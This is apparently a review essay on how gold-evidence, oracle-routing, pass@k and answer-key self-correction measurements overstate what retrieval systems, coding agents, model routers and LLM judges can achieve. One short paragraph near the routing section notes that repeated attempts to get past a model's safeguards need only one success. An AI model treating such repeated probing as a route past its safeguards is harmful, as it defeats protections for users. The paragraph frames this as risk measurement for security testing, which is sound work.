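The 29.4-point gain was measured on 715 questions selected because the evidence had gone missing. Hua and colleagues compare it with the gains from standard remedies, such as giving the reader four times as much text, none of which added more than 2.2 points. But those gains are averages over whole benchmarks. Over all 7,378 questions that the researchers traced, the swap's 210 extra correct answers amount to a gain of 2.8 points, about the same as the best remedy's.

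The swap also misses some errors that occur before the text reaches the reader. For 7.6% of the questions whose source page supported the answer, some evidence was missing from every stored chunk, so there was no complete chunk to swap in. Usually, the software that extracts text from web pages had dropped part of a table or a caption. The researchers' own system, which goes back to the original pages and rebuilds table rows along with their headings, raised accuracy by 5.0 points across the benchmarks, more than the swap would have.

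### Small models that fail with the answer in front of them

In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (March 2026), Pandey reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Pandey first asked each model 1,000 questions without passages, then separated the ones it got right from the ones it got wrong. In the oracle condition, the model received a passage containing the answer, ranked first. Pandey found such a passage for 756 questions.

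Qwen2.5-7B, the largest of the four models in this condition, correctly answered 14.6% of the questions it had missed before. The 3-billion-parameter version answered 12.8% of those it had missed, and a 360-million-parameter model answered none. The passage also caused the 7B model to lose 41.6% of the answers it had previously got right, though it still gained a net 4.2 points over all 756 questions. By the rule above, reading would be the much bigger problem for these models.

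That conclusion depends on the passages being good evidence, and many of them probably were not. Pandey accepted any passage that contained the answer as a string of text, so in the Tarnbeck archive, a programme for the 1934 flower show would qualify. The passages came from about 2% of Wikipedia, sampled by article title, so the sample would include the article behind a given question only about one time in fifty. Yet three quarters of the questions had a matching passage. Other articles can support an answer too, but many of these matches must be coincidences.

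Pandey classed 61% of the 7B model's failures as irrelevant text and 24% as refusals, in which the model replied that it could not find the answer. A refusal was sensible if the passage didn't support the answer, for example if it mentioned Andrew Lloyd Webber without saying that he wrote *The Phantom of the Opera*. Pandey acknowledges that some matches may be incidental and reports that removing the 15% of passages with the lowest retrieval scores changed the results by at most one point. That check would miss the problem if passages that don't support the answer were common throughout the set.

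The study also scored answers strictly, by exact match, which accepts "1889" as the year the Eiffel Tower was completed but rejects a full sentence ending in that year. Accepting partial and wordy answers would raise the 7B model's score from 14.6% to about 21%.

The same model looks capable on a different benchmark. In *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*, Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B multiple-choice questions about Latin American culture. It answered 60.2% correctly when given only the question and 93.4% when also given five passages from an ordinary retriever. Each question came from one of the articles being searched, so the collection contained the evidence.

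The studies are easier to compare by the share of initially wrong answers that the new text corrected. Hua and colleagues' reader first answered with three chunks that lacked the evidence, while the others first answered with no text.

| Study | Reader | Text supplied | Scoring | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey | Qwen2.5-3B | Passage containing the answer string | Exact match | 12.8% |
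| Pandey | Qwen2.5-7B | Passage containing the answer string | Exact match | 14.6% |
| Hua and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | Chunk containing all the quoted evidence | Model as grader | 62% |
| Poulenard and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Five retrieved passages | Choice of four options | At least 83% |

Model size alone cannot explain this, since the 3B model appears at both the bottom and the top. Multiple choice makes the task easier because a random guess is right a quarter of the time and, as Poulenard and colleagues note, a partly relevant text may be enough to rule out the wrong options. Pandey also ran the Qwen models in a compressed 4-bit form, which may have reduced their accuracy. The quality of the passages and the scoring method are the most likely causes of most of the difference. Small models probably fail to use good evidence more often than large ones, but the 85% failure rate is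 a poor estimate of how often.

### Supplying the place to edit

For a coding agent, the corresponding stages are finding the code to change and writing the change. Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, tested the writing stage alone. The study started with all 71 tasks whose developer patch edits two or more files in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, and dropped one because the developers' patch failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the files the developers had edited, as in SWE-bench's own file-supplied setting, and had to write the whole change in one attempt without running any code.

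| How the edited files appeared | Average length in tokens | Tasks resolved out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 25,426 | 19 (27%) |
| Edited parts in full, the rest as an outline | 8,629 | 23 (33%) |
| Edited parts in full, the rest deleted | 6,876 | 25 (36%) |

The model failed on about two thirds of the tasks even when given the right files. Better search would not have prevented these failures. An agent that could run the tests and try again might have avoided some of them, so they are partly the result of allowing a single attempt.

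The shortest version did best, but both shortened versions show in full only the code that the developers changed. This tells the model where to make its edits, which the complete files don't do. The difference between 19 and 25 therefore combines the effect of a shorter input with the effect of a more precise hint. Sam-Bodden treats only the two shortened versions as a clean comparison, because they contain the same hint. The outlines made no detectable difference in that comparison.

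With only 70 tasks, chance affects the results. Sam-Bodden repeated the shortest condition with identical prompts and the model's randomness setting at zero. The number of resolved tasks fell from 25 to 23, and six tasks (about 9%) had a different outcome.

*SWE Context Bench* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supplied a much weaker kind of gold material. The researchers collected 376 coding tasks that developers had linked to earlier tasks, for example by citing an old issue in a new one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the earlier tasks, and the researchers kept the closing summary of each attempt, about 217 tokens long. In the gold condition, an agent starting a new task received the summary from the linked earlier task.

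| Agent's model | Resolved without a summary | Resolved with the gold summary | Extra tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.68% | 23.40% | 14 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 22.60% | 23.94% | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 16.22% | 21.54% | 20 |
| GLM-5 | 18.35% | 19.41% | 4 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 19.68% | 22.07% | 9 |

All five models improved, which suggests a real benefit overall, but the gain for GPT-5.3 Codex is too small to interpret by itself. If 9% of outcomes changed between identical runs here too, that would be about 32 tasks, and a net difference of five could easily arise by chance.

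The gold label in this benchmark identifies a related piece of past work, not the code to change, so its small effect doesn't mean that the right context hardly helps a strong coding agent. Zhu and colleagues also deliberately did not filter the earlier attempts for quality, so a summary may describe a fix that failed. Even with the summaries, GPT-5.3 Codex still had most of the search to do. It found the right file for 57% of tasks with the summary and 54% without it, and the right function for 18% with the summary and 19% without it.

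The right past task also helped more as a summary than as a complete record. On a smaller set of 99 tasks, Sonnet 4.5 resolved 26 with no past material, 34 with the gold summary, and 27 with the complete record of the same earlier attempt, which averaged over 25,000 tokens. When the agent had to choose a summary itself, it found the linked one for 36% of tasks and resolved 22 tasks in total.

Summaries can also leave out details a model needs. In a separate test, Sam-Bodden asked Sonnet 4.6 three questions about the behaviour of each of 15 pieces of Python code. The model answered 27 of the 45 questions correctly from the code, but only four from a prose summary. The result was the same whether Sonnet 4.6 or a far smaller model had written the summary. A tester who supplied the right code only as a summary might mistake this loss of detail for a failure of reasoning.

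### When the gold material contains the answer

Longer pipelines make it possible to replace several stages. In *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) created 1,680 questions about a simulated retail business whose records consist of database tables and collections of text. One of the harder questions asks for the net revenue of all sellers with a higher conversion rate than a given seller. The system has to look up that seller's rate, find the sellers above it, and add up their revenue.

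The researchers supplied gold information at four points in their system, RetailRAG. They gave it the right source to search at each step, the right plan, the right answers to the intermediate steps, or the evidence for every step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on questions that combine two steps (level 2) or three (level 3).

| Gold information | Level 2, tables | Level 2, text | Level 2, both | Level 3, tables | Level 3, text | Level 3, both |
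|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1 | 40.0 | 46.4 | 38.1 | 22.1 | 25.5 |
| Sources | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.0 | 39.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Plan | 69.0 | 32.9 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 25.0 | 44.4 |
| Intermediate answers | 46.9 | 44.2 | 61.9 | 50.2 | 43.3 | 46.9 |
| Evidence | 97.5 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 97.1 | 98.7 |

Three of the substitutions lowered the score, including the gold plan on two-step text questions (by seven points) and the gold intermediate answers on two-step table questions (by nine). The later stages may have worked better with the system's own plans than with someone else's, though some of the differences could be due to chance. Whatever the reason, a correct input is not necessarily the most useful one for the next stage.

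These gains overlap heavily, so they don't measure each stage's separate share of the errors. A system given the gold evidence doesn't need to choose sources, plan or search, so the gain from gold evidence covers every stage before the final answer. A system given only the right sources still has to write the query.

Choi and colleagues conclude from the last row that the main difficulty is retrieving the evidence, and that interpreting it is not a bottleneck. But the evidence may already contain the answer. For questions about tables, the benchmark's gold evidence includes the rows that the correct database query returns. If the question asks for one seller's total revenue, the query returns that total, and the model only has to repeat it. So "retrieving" the evidence includes deciding what to calculate and writing the query, which most people would call reasoning. The 97–99% scores show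 that the model can report a result once it has one.

Some gold material states the answer, and some only gives the facts needed to infer it. Suppose the Tarnbeck council report, dated 1935, says "The baths reopened in 1934". The reader can copy the year. If the report instead says "The baths reopened last spring", the reader has to find the report's date and subtract one. Annotators would mark either paragraph as gold evidence, but only the second tests inference. A benchmark full of paragraphs like the first will make reading look easy and retrieval look like the bottleneck by comparison.

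Searching for the answer string is a useful first check, but it doesn't settle which kind of test an item is. In one item from *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, a sentence hidden in a long text says that a character named Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question asks which character cannot eat brandade. The answer, "Stuart", appears in the evidence, but to pick it the reader must know that brandade contains fish and that vegans do not eat fish.

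### Controls for copying

Ma and colleagues' oracle agent reads the finished function before selecting code, and their filter is meant to stop it from passing the function on. The agent otherwise uses the same tools and output format as their ordinary retrieval agent, so the two are closely comparable.

The filter still lets through information about the function, because the finished project contains its tests and callers. Without copying a line of the function, a call can reveal what kind of input it expects, and a test can include the exact output for a given input. Ma and colleagues allowed this deliberately, so that their reference would cover ordinary retrievers that search at the moment of completion and may find the same code. Their own agents prepare material earlier, from a version of the project that lacks this code. The gap between those agents and the oracle therefore reflects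 both better selection and access to code added later.

The selection itself can also hint at the solution, even when no forbidden text gets through. If the oracle agent picks one helper function out of hundreds, the completion model can reasonably infer that the solution should call it. Filtering the wording cannot remove that hint, because the condition is meant to point the model to the right material.

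Shortening the material to avoid giving too much away can make the task impossible. To check for this, Sam-Bodden confirmed before running the model that all three versions of the files contained, word for word, the code needed to make each of the developers' edits.

Changing a fact in the evidence tests whether the reader is using that evidence. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* added a second sentence to items like the one about Stuart, to supply the general knowledge that the question needs. In another version, this sentence contradicted real-world facts, and the correct answer was the one that followed from the text. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, fell from 79% correct to 72%, so it mostly followed the text. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 28% to 8%. A reader that succeeds only when the evidence agrees with common knowledge may be answering from memory, in which case its gold-evidence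 score overstates how well it reads.

A good control for copying is a passage that contains the answer but doesn't support it. Testers could give the Tarnbeck reader the programme for the 1934 flower show and ask when the baths reopened. A careful reader would reply that the programme doesn't give the reopening date. If the reader answers "1934" about as often as it does with the council report, its success with the report is weak evidence that it understood it.

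## How much does perfect choice among models or answers overstate?

Unlike tests that supply gold evidence, routing studies usually leave the models and their inputs unchanged and use the answer key only to pick the best result. They then compare this perfect router with a real one built to raise accuracy or save money.

### Two versions of perfect routing

The perfect router's score may be either the single-choice ceiling, which allows one model per question, or the more lenient any-correct score, which counts a question as correct if at least one model answers it correctly.

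Chen gives a simple case in which the any-correct score is far higher than a router could achieve. Ten models each have a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, so a router has a 10% chance whichever model it picks. If the models' errors are independent, all ten fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9%, and the any-correct score is 65.1%. The extra 55 points come from making ten attempts and using the answer key to find a correct one, which a router limited to one attempt cannot do.

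Write p for each model's chance of answering a particular question correctly. Then

single-choice ceiling = max p

any-correct score, if errors are independent = 1 − ∏(1 − p),

where ∏ multiplies the models' chances of failure together. Chen calls the difference between the two scores the premium. With independent errors, it equals the chance that the best model fails times the chance that at least one of the others succeeds. For the Tarnbeck question, where the three models had success rates of 30%, 60% and 20%, the premium is 0.4 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8), or 17.6 points. It would disappear if one model were certain to be right, or if only one model had any chance at all.

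Both scores must be calculated for each question and then averaged. Suppose a benchmark has two questions, and one model always answers only the first correctly while another always answers only the second correctly. Each model scores 50%, but a perfect router would score 100%.

### Why success rates are not enough

The product formula assumes independent errors, and the success rates alone do not show whether that assumption holds. Suppose two models each answer a question correctly half the time. If they always succeed on the same runs, the any-correct score is 50%. If each succeeds exactly when the other fails, it is 100%. Independence gives 75%. Chen proves that, in general, the any-correct score can take any value from

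max p to min(1, Σp),

where Σp is the sum of the success rates. For the ten models with a 10% chance each, this range runs from 10% to 100%.

Independence is a reasonable assumption when each model generates its response from its own random numbers, and the product formula then gives the right answer for that experiment. Chen describes a set-up where independence would fail because every model uses the same random number at each step of generating its response.

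A more likely mistake is to put benchmark averages into the formula. Two models that each score 50% on a benchmark may answer the same half of the questions correctly. The formula would then give 75%, but the true any-correct score would be 50%.

### The maximum of noisy estimates

Testers have to estimate the models' true success rates from a few recorded responses. The model with the highest estimate is often one that got lucky, so that estimate tends to be too high. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. *The Capability Frontier* traces the idea to a 1971 paper on auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

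Suppose two models each have exactly a 50% chance on a question and their errors are independent. The true ceiling is 50%, the true any-correct score is 75%, and the true premium is 25 points. A tester who estimates the success rates from recorded responses would get these results on average:

| Responses per model | Estimated ceiling | Estimated any-correct score | Estimated premium (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
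| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.0 |
| 2 | 68.8% | 75.0% | 6.3 |
| 10 | 58.8% | 75.0% | 16.2 |
| 30 | 55.1% | 75.0% | 19.9 |
| Unlimited | 50.0% | 75.0% | 25.0 |

When a benchmark keeps only one response per model, every estimated success rate is either 0 or 1, so the two scores are identical and the benchmark cannot separate them. More responses reduce the error in the ceiling, but in this example halving that error takes about four times as many responses.

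Chen points out that the same bias makes the estimated premium too small. If the responses are independent, the any-correct estimate is right on average but the ceiling estimate is too high, and the premium is the difference between them. Chen also derives a limit on the average size of the error, but for 11 models with 30 responses each it is 20 points, which is far too loose to use as a correction.

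### How large the premium is in practice

Chen measured the premium on recorded responses from 11 open-weight models, each of which answered every question 30 times. The questions came from GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science).

| Benchmark | Best single model | Single-choice ceiling | Any-correct score | Premium (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
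| GSM8K | 96.3% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 0.37 |
| MATH-500 | 82.6% | 87.7% | 91.3% | 3.54 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 50.4% | 82.7% | 87.8% | 5.10 |

These premiums are much smaller than the 55 points in the invented example. On 485 of the 500 GSM8K questions and 117 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, at least one model was right all 30 times, which leaves no room for a premium. Where there was a premium, it averaged about 14 to 16 points. The models also ran at a low randomness setting, which probably made them repeat their answers and kept the premium down.

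On GPQA-Diamond, the gap between the best single model and the ceiling is 32 points, far larger than the premium. A router could close it only by predicting which model would do best on each question. Some of that may be impossible to predict, because each question has four options and models can guess correctly. A model that can't work out the answer but picks the same option every time will look completely reliable on about a quarter of such questions, and the single-choice ceiling includes those lucky guesses.

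The premium also depends on which models are in the pool. On GPQA-Diamond, it was 0.55 points for three sizes of the same model, Qwen2.5, and 9.63 points for a six-model group, the largest premium among 2,047 possible groups. The 9.63 figure is high partly because that group was selected for having the largest premium. The full pool's premium ranged from 5.10 to 6.63 points, depending on the grading rule.

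Chen then built a simple router for MATH-500. For each question, it found earlier questions with similar wording and chose the model that had done best on them. On 100 questions held back for testing, it scored 79.7%, slightly below the 80.0% from always using the model that had done best on the training questions. The ceiling was 85.0% and the any-correct score was 88.3%, so there was apparently room for improvement. Testing one basic router on 100 questions is not enough to show that a better one would also fail.

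*When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026) repeated the measurement in November with stronger models. Llama-3.3-70B and two NVIDIA reasoning models, Nemotron Nano 9B and Nemotron Super 49B, each answered all 500 MATH-500 problems 30 times. Nano was the best single model, at 96.1%. For all three models together, the any-correct score was 98.0%, 0.59 points above the estimated ceiling of 97.4%. This premium was between 0.22 and 0.52 points for pairs of models. The earlier study found a premium of 3.54 points, but it used different models, a different number of them and different settings, so the drop cannot be attributed to stronger models alone.

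The follow-up also shows how unreliable a reference based on single responses can be. With only one response from each model, the any-correct score for the three models would have ranged from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on which of the 30 was used. For Llama and Super, the range was 95.2% to 98.0%, a spread of 2.8 points, while the estimated ceiling for this pair was only 0.58 points above the better model's score.

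### What real routers gain

*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) separates three quantities: the gain of the any-correct score over the best single model; the largest gain possible for a router given only certain information, such as the text of the question; and the gain a trained router achieves.

The second quantity can be zero even when the first is large. Suppose that on each question exactly one of two models is right, and nothing in the question indicates which. The any-correct score is 100%, but every router scores 50% on average. If a router performs poorly in practice, the questions may still contain clues that a better router could use.

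Shihab and colleagues tested eight small open-weight models on 1,100 questions from four benchmarks. Each model gave one repeatable answer per question, so the whole gap came from different models being right on different questions, not from extra random attempts. The strongest router in the comparison was a text classifier trained to predict which models would answer correctly.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Best router | Any-correct score | Share of the gap closed |
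|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 87.3% | 88.7% | 97.0% | 14.4% |
| HellaSwag | 65.7% | 68.3% | 93.7% | 9.3% |
| GSM8K | 66.0% | 67.5% | 86.0% | 7.5% |
| MMLU | 60.7% | 63.0% | 91.3% | 7.6% |

In total, the router answered 22 more questions correctly than the best single models did, out of a possible gain of 245. This gain is uncertain. Shihab and colleagues calculated confidence intervals that account for picking the best of several routers and the best of several models on the same data. For the 11 selection rules they covered, the interval for the best rule's gain started at zero on every benchmark. The intervals for the gap between the best single model and the any-correct score were above zero on all four benchmarks, so the models complement one another.

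Guessing may explain a good part of that gap. Three of these benchmarks are multiple choice with four options. If eight people guessed independently at random, at least one would be right 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸). The any-correct score on MMLU was 91.3%. Models don't guess independently, since they know some answers and share some mistakes, but the comparison shows that a high any-correct score means little on a multiple-choice test. Guessing cannot explain the 20-point gap on GSM8K, where models have to work out numerical answers.

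The models in this study have at most 7 billion parameters, but LLMRouterBench, a larger comparison of ten routing methods with 33 models on 21 datasets, found much the same pattern. Shihab and colleagues cite its average scores of 68.0% for the best single model, 71.9% for the best router, and 91.6% for the any-correct reference. Using the test results to choose the best model for each dataset gave 73.1%. Most of the gap to the any-correct reference therefore comes from choosing models for individual questions within a dataset, where a router has weaker clues than the general topic.

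Selection can work better when the problems have informative features that a program can measure. Zhang and colleagues compared two-step algorithm selectors, which pick a family and then a member of it, with simpler ones that don't use families. On PROTEUS-2014, a set of constraint problems with 22 solvers, the two-step system led by 33 points under the usual scoring, which credited it with the best solver in the chosen family. When a trained selector had to pick the solver, the lead fell to 20 points, so the usual scoring had exaggerated the advantage, but most of it remained.

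On the other four benchmarks, the lead was smaller to begin with. In four of the ten comparisons across all five benchmarks, the two-step system was ahead under the generous scoring but slightly behind when it had to make both choices itself. On TabRepo, for example, one version went from 4.7 points ahead to 0.4 behind. Across the five benchmarks, crediting the best member of the family raised the two-step systems' scores by about 1 to 13 points.

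Zhang and colleagues tested whether a weak selector caused the gap. Other types of selector did not remove it. On PROTEUS-2014, giving the selector 198 measurements of each problem instead of 36 reduced the gap from 13 points to 10, but some of the extra measurements would not be available until after the system had chosen a family. Training the first step to predict how well the real second step would do in each family helped more broadly, shrinking the gap on all five benchmarks and improving the final score on four.

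### The claim that benchmarks miss 82%

*The Capability Frontier* draws a much more optimistic conclusion, stated in its full title, that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. It covers 21 models and 16 benchmarks, with ten responses from each model to every question.

This paper takes selection bias more seriously than most work on routing. The researchers measured how the estimated ceiling falls as the number of responses grows, then extended the curve to estimate where it would settle. They compared the results with a statistical model that gives each question a difficulty and a topic, and each AI model an aptitude for each topic. The correction lowered the average ceiling only from 89.4% to 88.8%, but lowered it by 4.5 points on BigCodeBench. Ten responses are few for extending the curve, because in the paper's simulations the bias followed a simple curve only after about 50.

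The corrected ceiling is 88.8%, while the best model on each benchmark scores 82.4% on average. The paper reports this as a 54% reduction in errors. That figure is the average of 16 separate reductions, so benchmarks with few errors left have a large influence. An increase from 95.1% to 99.3% on a C++ test counts as an 86% reduction, while an increase from 40.8% to 49.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 counts as 14%. Calculating the reduction from the average scores is also legitimate and gives 36%, with errors falling from 17.6% to 11.2%.

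The 82% figure is an any-correct score. It assumes that all 21 models answer each question ten times and that a perfect judge then picks a correct response at no cost. With one response from each model, the reduction is 66%. Those single responses were enough to score 100% on GPQA-Diamond, though 21 random guessers would reach 99.8% on four-option questions. According to the paper's cost figures, collecting all 210 responses costs about 55 times as much as using the best single model. The researchers expect that a system could save much of this by stopping at the first correct response, but it would still need a way to recognise one.

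The paper describes the gains as "achievable today with existing models and straightforward inference-time strategies", but it tests neither a router nor a real judge, so it provides no direct evidence for this. It acknowledges that real judges make mistakes and cost money, and that the frontier "is not a deployment strategy". The 54% figure requires no judge, but it does require a router that can perfectly predict each model's chance of answering each question correctly. Results from real routers suggest such a router is a long way off.

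All 11 authors list an affiliation with Martian, which sells model routing and so has a commercial interest in large estimates of what routing can do. Their correction for bias lowers those estimates, which counts in the paper's favour. In their simulations, perfect routing gains more when the questions cover a wider mix of topics. This is a plausible reason to expect routing to do better on varied workloads than on a single benchmark.

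### Choosing after seeing the answers

In best-of-N selection, a model writes several responses to the same prompt, or several models write one each, and a judge, often another language model, picks one. The any-correct score is the accuracy this method would reach if the judge picked a correct response whenever there was one.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested real LLM judges on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses, each with an existing quality score that served as the reference. GPT-5 rated every response from 0 to 100, and the system kept the highest-rated one. This achieved 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have made. GPT-5 chose the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance.

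The same ratings looked respectable by the usual check, with a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all responses, but the correlation was only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. A judge can do well on the first measure by noticing that some prompts get better responses than others, which doesn't help it choose among four responses to one prompt. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different ratings, so two thirds of the pairs were tied. Landesberg gives the example of four responses worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge rates them all the same, the system has to pick at random and gets 0.74 on average.

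Better judges achieve much more of the possible improvement. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, five judges ranged from 18.6% (Llama-3.3-70B) to 69.4% (GPT-5.2). The reference scores are imperfect measures of quality, so some of the shortfall may come from errors in those scores. Mathematics avoids this problem because each answer is either right or wrong. On 512 problems with 32 responses each, judging achieved about 30% of the possible improvement.

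With two responses per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised GPT-5's share of the possible improvement from 21.1% to 61.2%, but some of the pairs included a deliberately bad response, which made the task easier. In a stricter test with four responses, comparing every pair did worse than rating each response separately. GPT-4.1-mini's share fell from 26.2% to 12.3% and GPT-5's from 79.8% to 68.6%, although these tests had only 100 and 40 prompts.

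Shihab and colleagues also tested selectors that were given all eight models' answers. A majority vote did worse than the best single model on all four benchmarks. A model that checked the answers gained two points on ARC-Challenge and nothing on the other three. A selector given the answers has more information than a router, but it still has to identify the correct one.

### Repeated sampling

The alternatives can also come from a single model. Researchers usually report the any-correct score for repeated attempts as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model produced n responses to a question and c of them were right, the standard estimate is

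pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct response. With 6 correct responses out of 30, for instance, pass@3 is 1 − 2,024/4,060, or about 50%.

This score can become very high even when the model is rarely right. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 250 independent attempts. "Large Language Monkeys" (Brown et al., 2024) made this effect widely known. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, the share of issues that an open-weight model solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

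The benchmark's own tests were used to identify which of the 250 attempts had worked. A developer facing a new bug would not normally have those tests, because people usually write them along with the fix. The 56% therefore measures how often at least one attempt worked, and a real system would still have to find the working patch among the failures. On tasks with no automatic check, Brown and colleagues found that results from choosing answers by majority vote or with scoring models stopped improving after several hundred attempts, even as the any-correct score continued to rise.

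Sampling one model repeatedly is also a useful comparison for routing. In the November 2026 follow-up, Chen found that asking Nemotron Nano the same question three times gave an any-correct score of 97.99%. Asking each of the three models once gave the same score to two decimal places. Two attempts by Nano scored 97.54%, against 97.70% for one attempt each by Nano and Super. On these problems, almost all the benefit of using several models came from having more attempts, and Nano's attempts also ran much faster than Super's. Llama-3.3-70B, a weaker model, reached only 91.0% even after 30 attempts.

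### When one correct answer is enough

An any-correct score describes a deployable system if the user has a way to recognise a correct response. Formal mathematics is the clearest case. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, and it doesn't need a reference solution. A system can generate a thousand proofs, check each one, and return the first that passes. Its success rate is the any-correct score over a thousand attempts. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement does not match what the user meant.

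The same is partly true of software. Tests that exist before the work begins are a real check, but faulty code may still pass them, and this matters more as correct attempts become rarer. Suppose a model writes a correct program 1% of the time, and every correct program passes the tests, as do 1% of the faulty ones. In 10,000 attempts, about 100 correct programs and 99 faulty ones would pass. A system that returned the first program to pass would be wrong about half the time, even though its any-correct score would be close to 100%.

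Even with a perfect checker, a system that makes ten attempts should be compared with a single model that also gets ten attempts and the same checker. Otherwise, any gain from the extra attempts will look like an advantage of the system's design.

Any-correct scores also suit some security tests. An attacker who can try a hundred prompts and see which one gets past a model's safeguards needs only one success. The risk is then the chance that at least one attempt works, which the average success rate of a single attempt would understate.

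## What happens when a method uses correct labels that deployment will lack?

The answer key can also be part of a method. It might determine when a model stops revising its answer, which settings a classifier uses, or what extra input a medical model receives. Such a method needs a correct label (the gold answer or another true value that annotators supplied), which nobody will have for a new question or patient.

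### Stopping when the answer is right

Some early studies of self-correction used the answer key to stop reviewing and revising an answer once it was right. They reported gains of about 7% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 15% on CommonSenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge. In 2023, Huang and colleagues repeated these experiments with at most two rounds of revision. They then removed the key, so every question went through both rounds. They also tested the models on HotpotQA, where the models had to answer from memory questions that combine facts from several articles.

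| Model | Benchmark | First answer | Key ends the loop | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

With the key, all six scores rose. Without it, all six ended below the first answer.

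The reason is that the key protects right answers. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, k the share of those that the model keeps, and f the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Then

final accuracy = a × k + (1 − a) × f.

Ending the loop at a right answer keeps every right answer (k = 1), so revision cannot lower accuracy. Without the correct labels, GPT-3.5 kept at most 55% of its right answers on CommonSenseQA (41.8 / 75.8), and fewer if it fixed any wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 usually left its answer alone, but its changes spoiled right answers more often than they fixed wrong ones.

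### What a blind guesser would score

Even the gains with the answer key are weak evidence that a model can correct its reasoning, because random guessing with the key also raises the score. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 five-option questions right and learns from the key which 25 it got wrong. If, without any further reasoning, it guesses at random among the four options it has not tried, it gets 6.25 more questions right on average, which raises the score to 81.25%. Three options are left for the remaining 18.75 questions, so a second round of guesses adds another 6.25 and the score reaches 87.5%. After four rounds the score is 100%.

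Huang and colleagues made this calculation for CommonSenseQA. Two rounds of blind guessing would fix half of the wrong answers, raising GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9% and GPT-4's to 91.0%. By reviewing its answers, GPT-3.5 did slightly better than guessing, at 89.7%, but GPT-4 reached only 85.5%. GPT-3.5 fixed 57% of its wrong answers and GPT-4 fixed 19%, though for GPT-4 that was only seven out of 36.

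Arithmetic problems have no short list of answer options to run through, so the equivalent comparison is a model that starts afresh on each attempt and stops at the first correct answer. This gives the any-correct score. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the rise from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K came from the reviews or from the extra attempts.

### One bit of feedback

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, July 2026) measured correcting wrong answers and keeping right ones separately. Each of its 709 questions gives a maths problem, a chosen answer and four explanations, and the model must pick the explanation that leads to that answer. In one condition, the model learned only whether its first attempt was right or wrong, then answered again. In another, it reviewed its answer without this signal.

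The last column below is calculated for a blind guesser that keeps every right answer and picks at random from the other three options when told it is wrong.

| Model | First answer | Review, no signal | Review, told right or wrong | Wrong answers fixed | Blind guesser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 75.0% | 74.1% | 77.6% | 17.1% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6% | 75.7% | 81.6% | 16.8% | 85.1% |
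| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 79.1% | 86.5% | 33.4% | 86.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 80.7% | 87.2% | 37.2% | 88.6% |

The signal helped all four models, but none did better than the blind guesser. Mistral and Llama fixed about half as many wrong answers as chance would. Claude fixed slightly more than chance would, but it also abandoned 2.7% of its right answers after being told they were right, which lowered its score by over two points. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model in the study, had few wrong answers and fixed 41.3% of them. Every model kept at least 97% of its right answers, and Tao and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to this, especially in the weaker models.

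Most of these models date from 2024. Two newer ones, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, also did slightly worse after reviewing their answers without a signal. Still, models may sometimes improve unaided. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that self-correction can raise accuracy, especially on complex reasoning, but some of the methods it tested use external help or extra training, and models already trained to reason gained little. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that whether unaided self-correction helps depends on the task.

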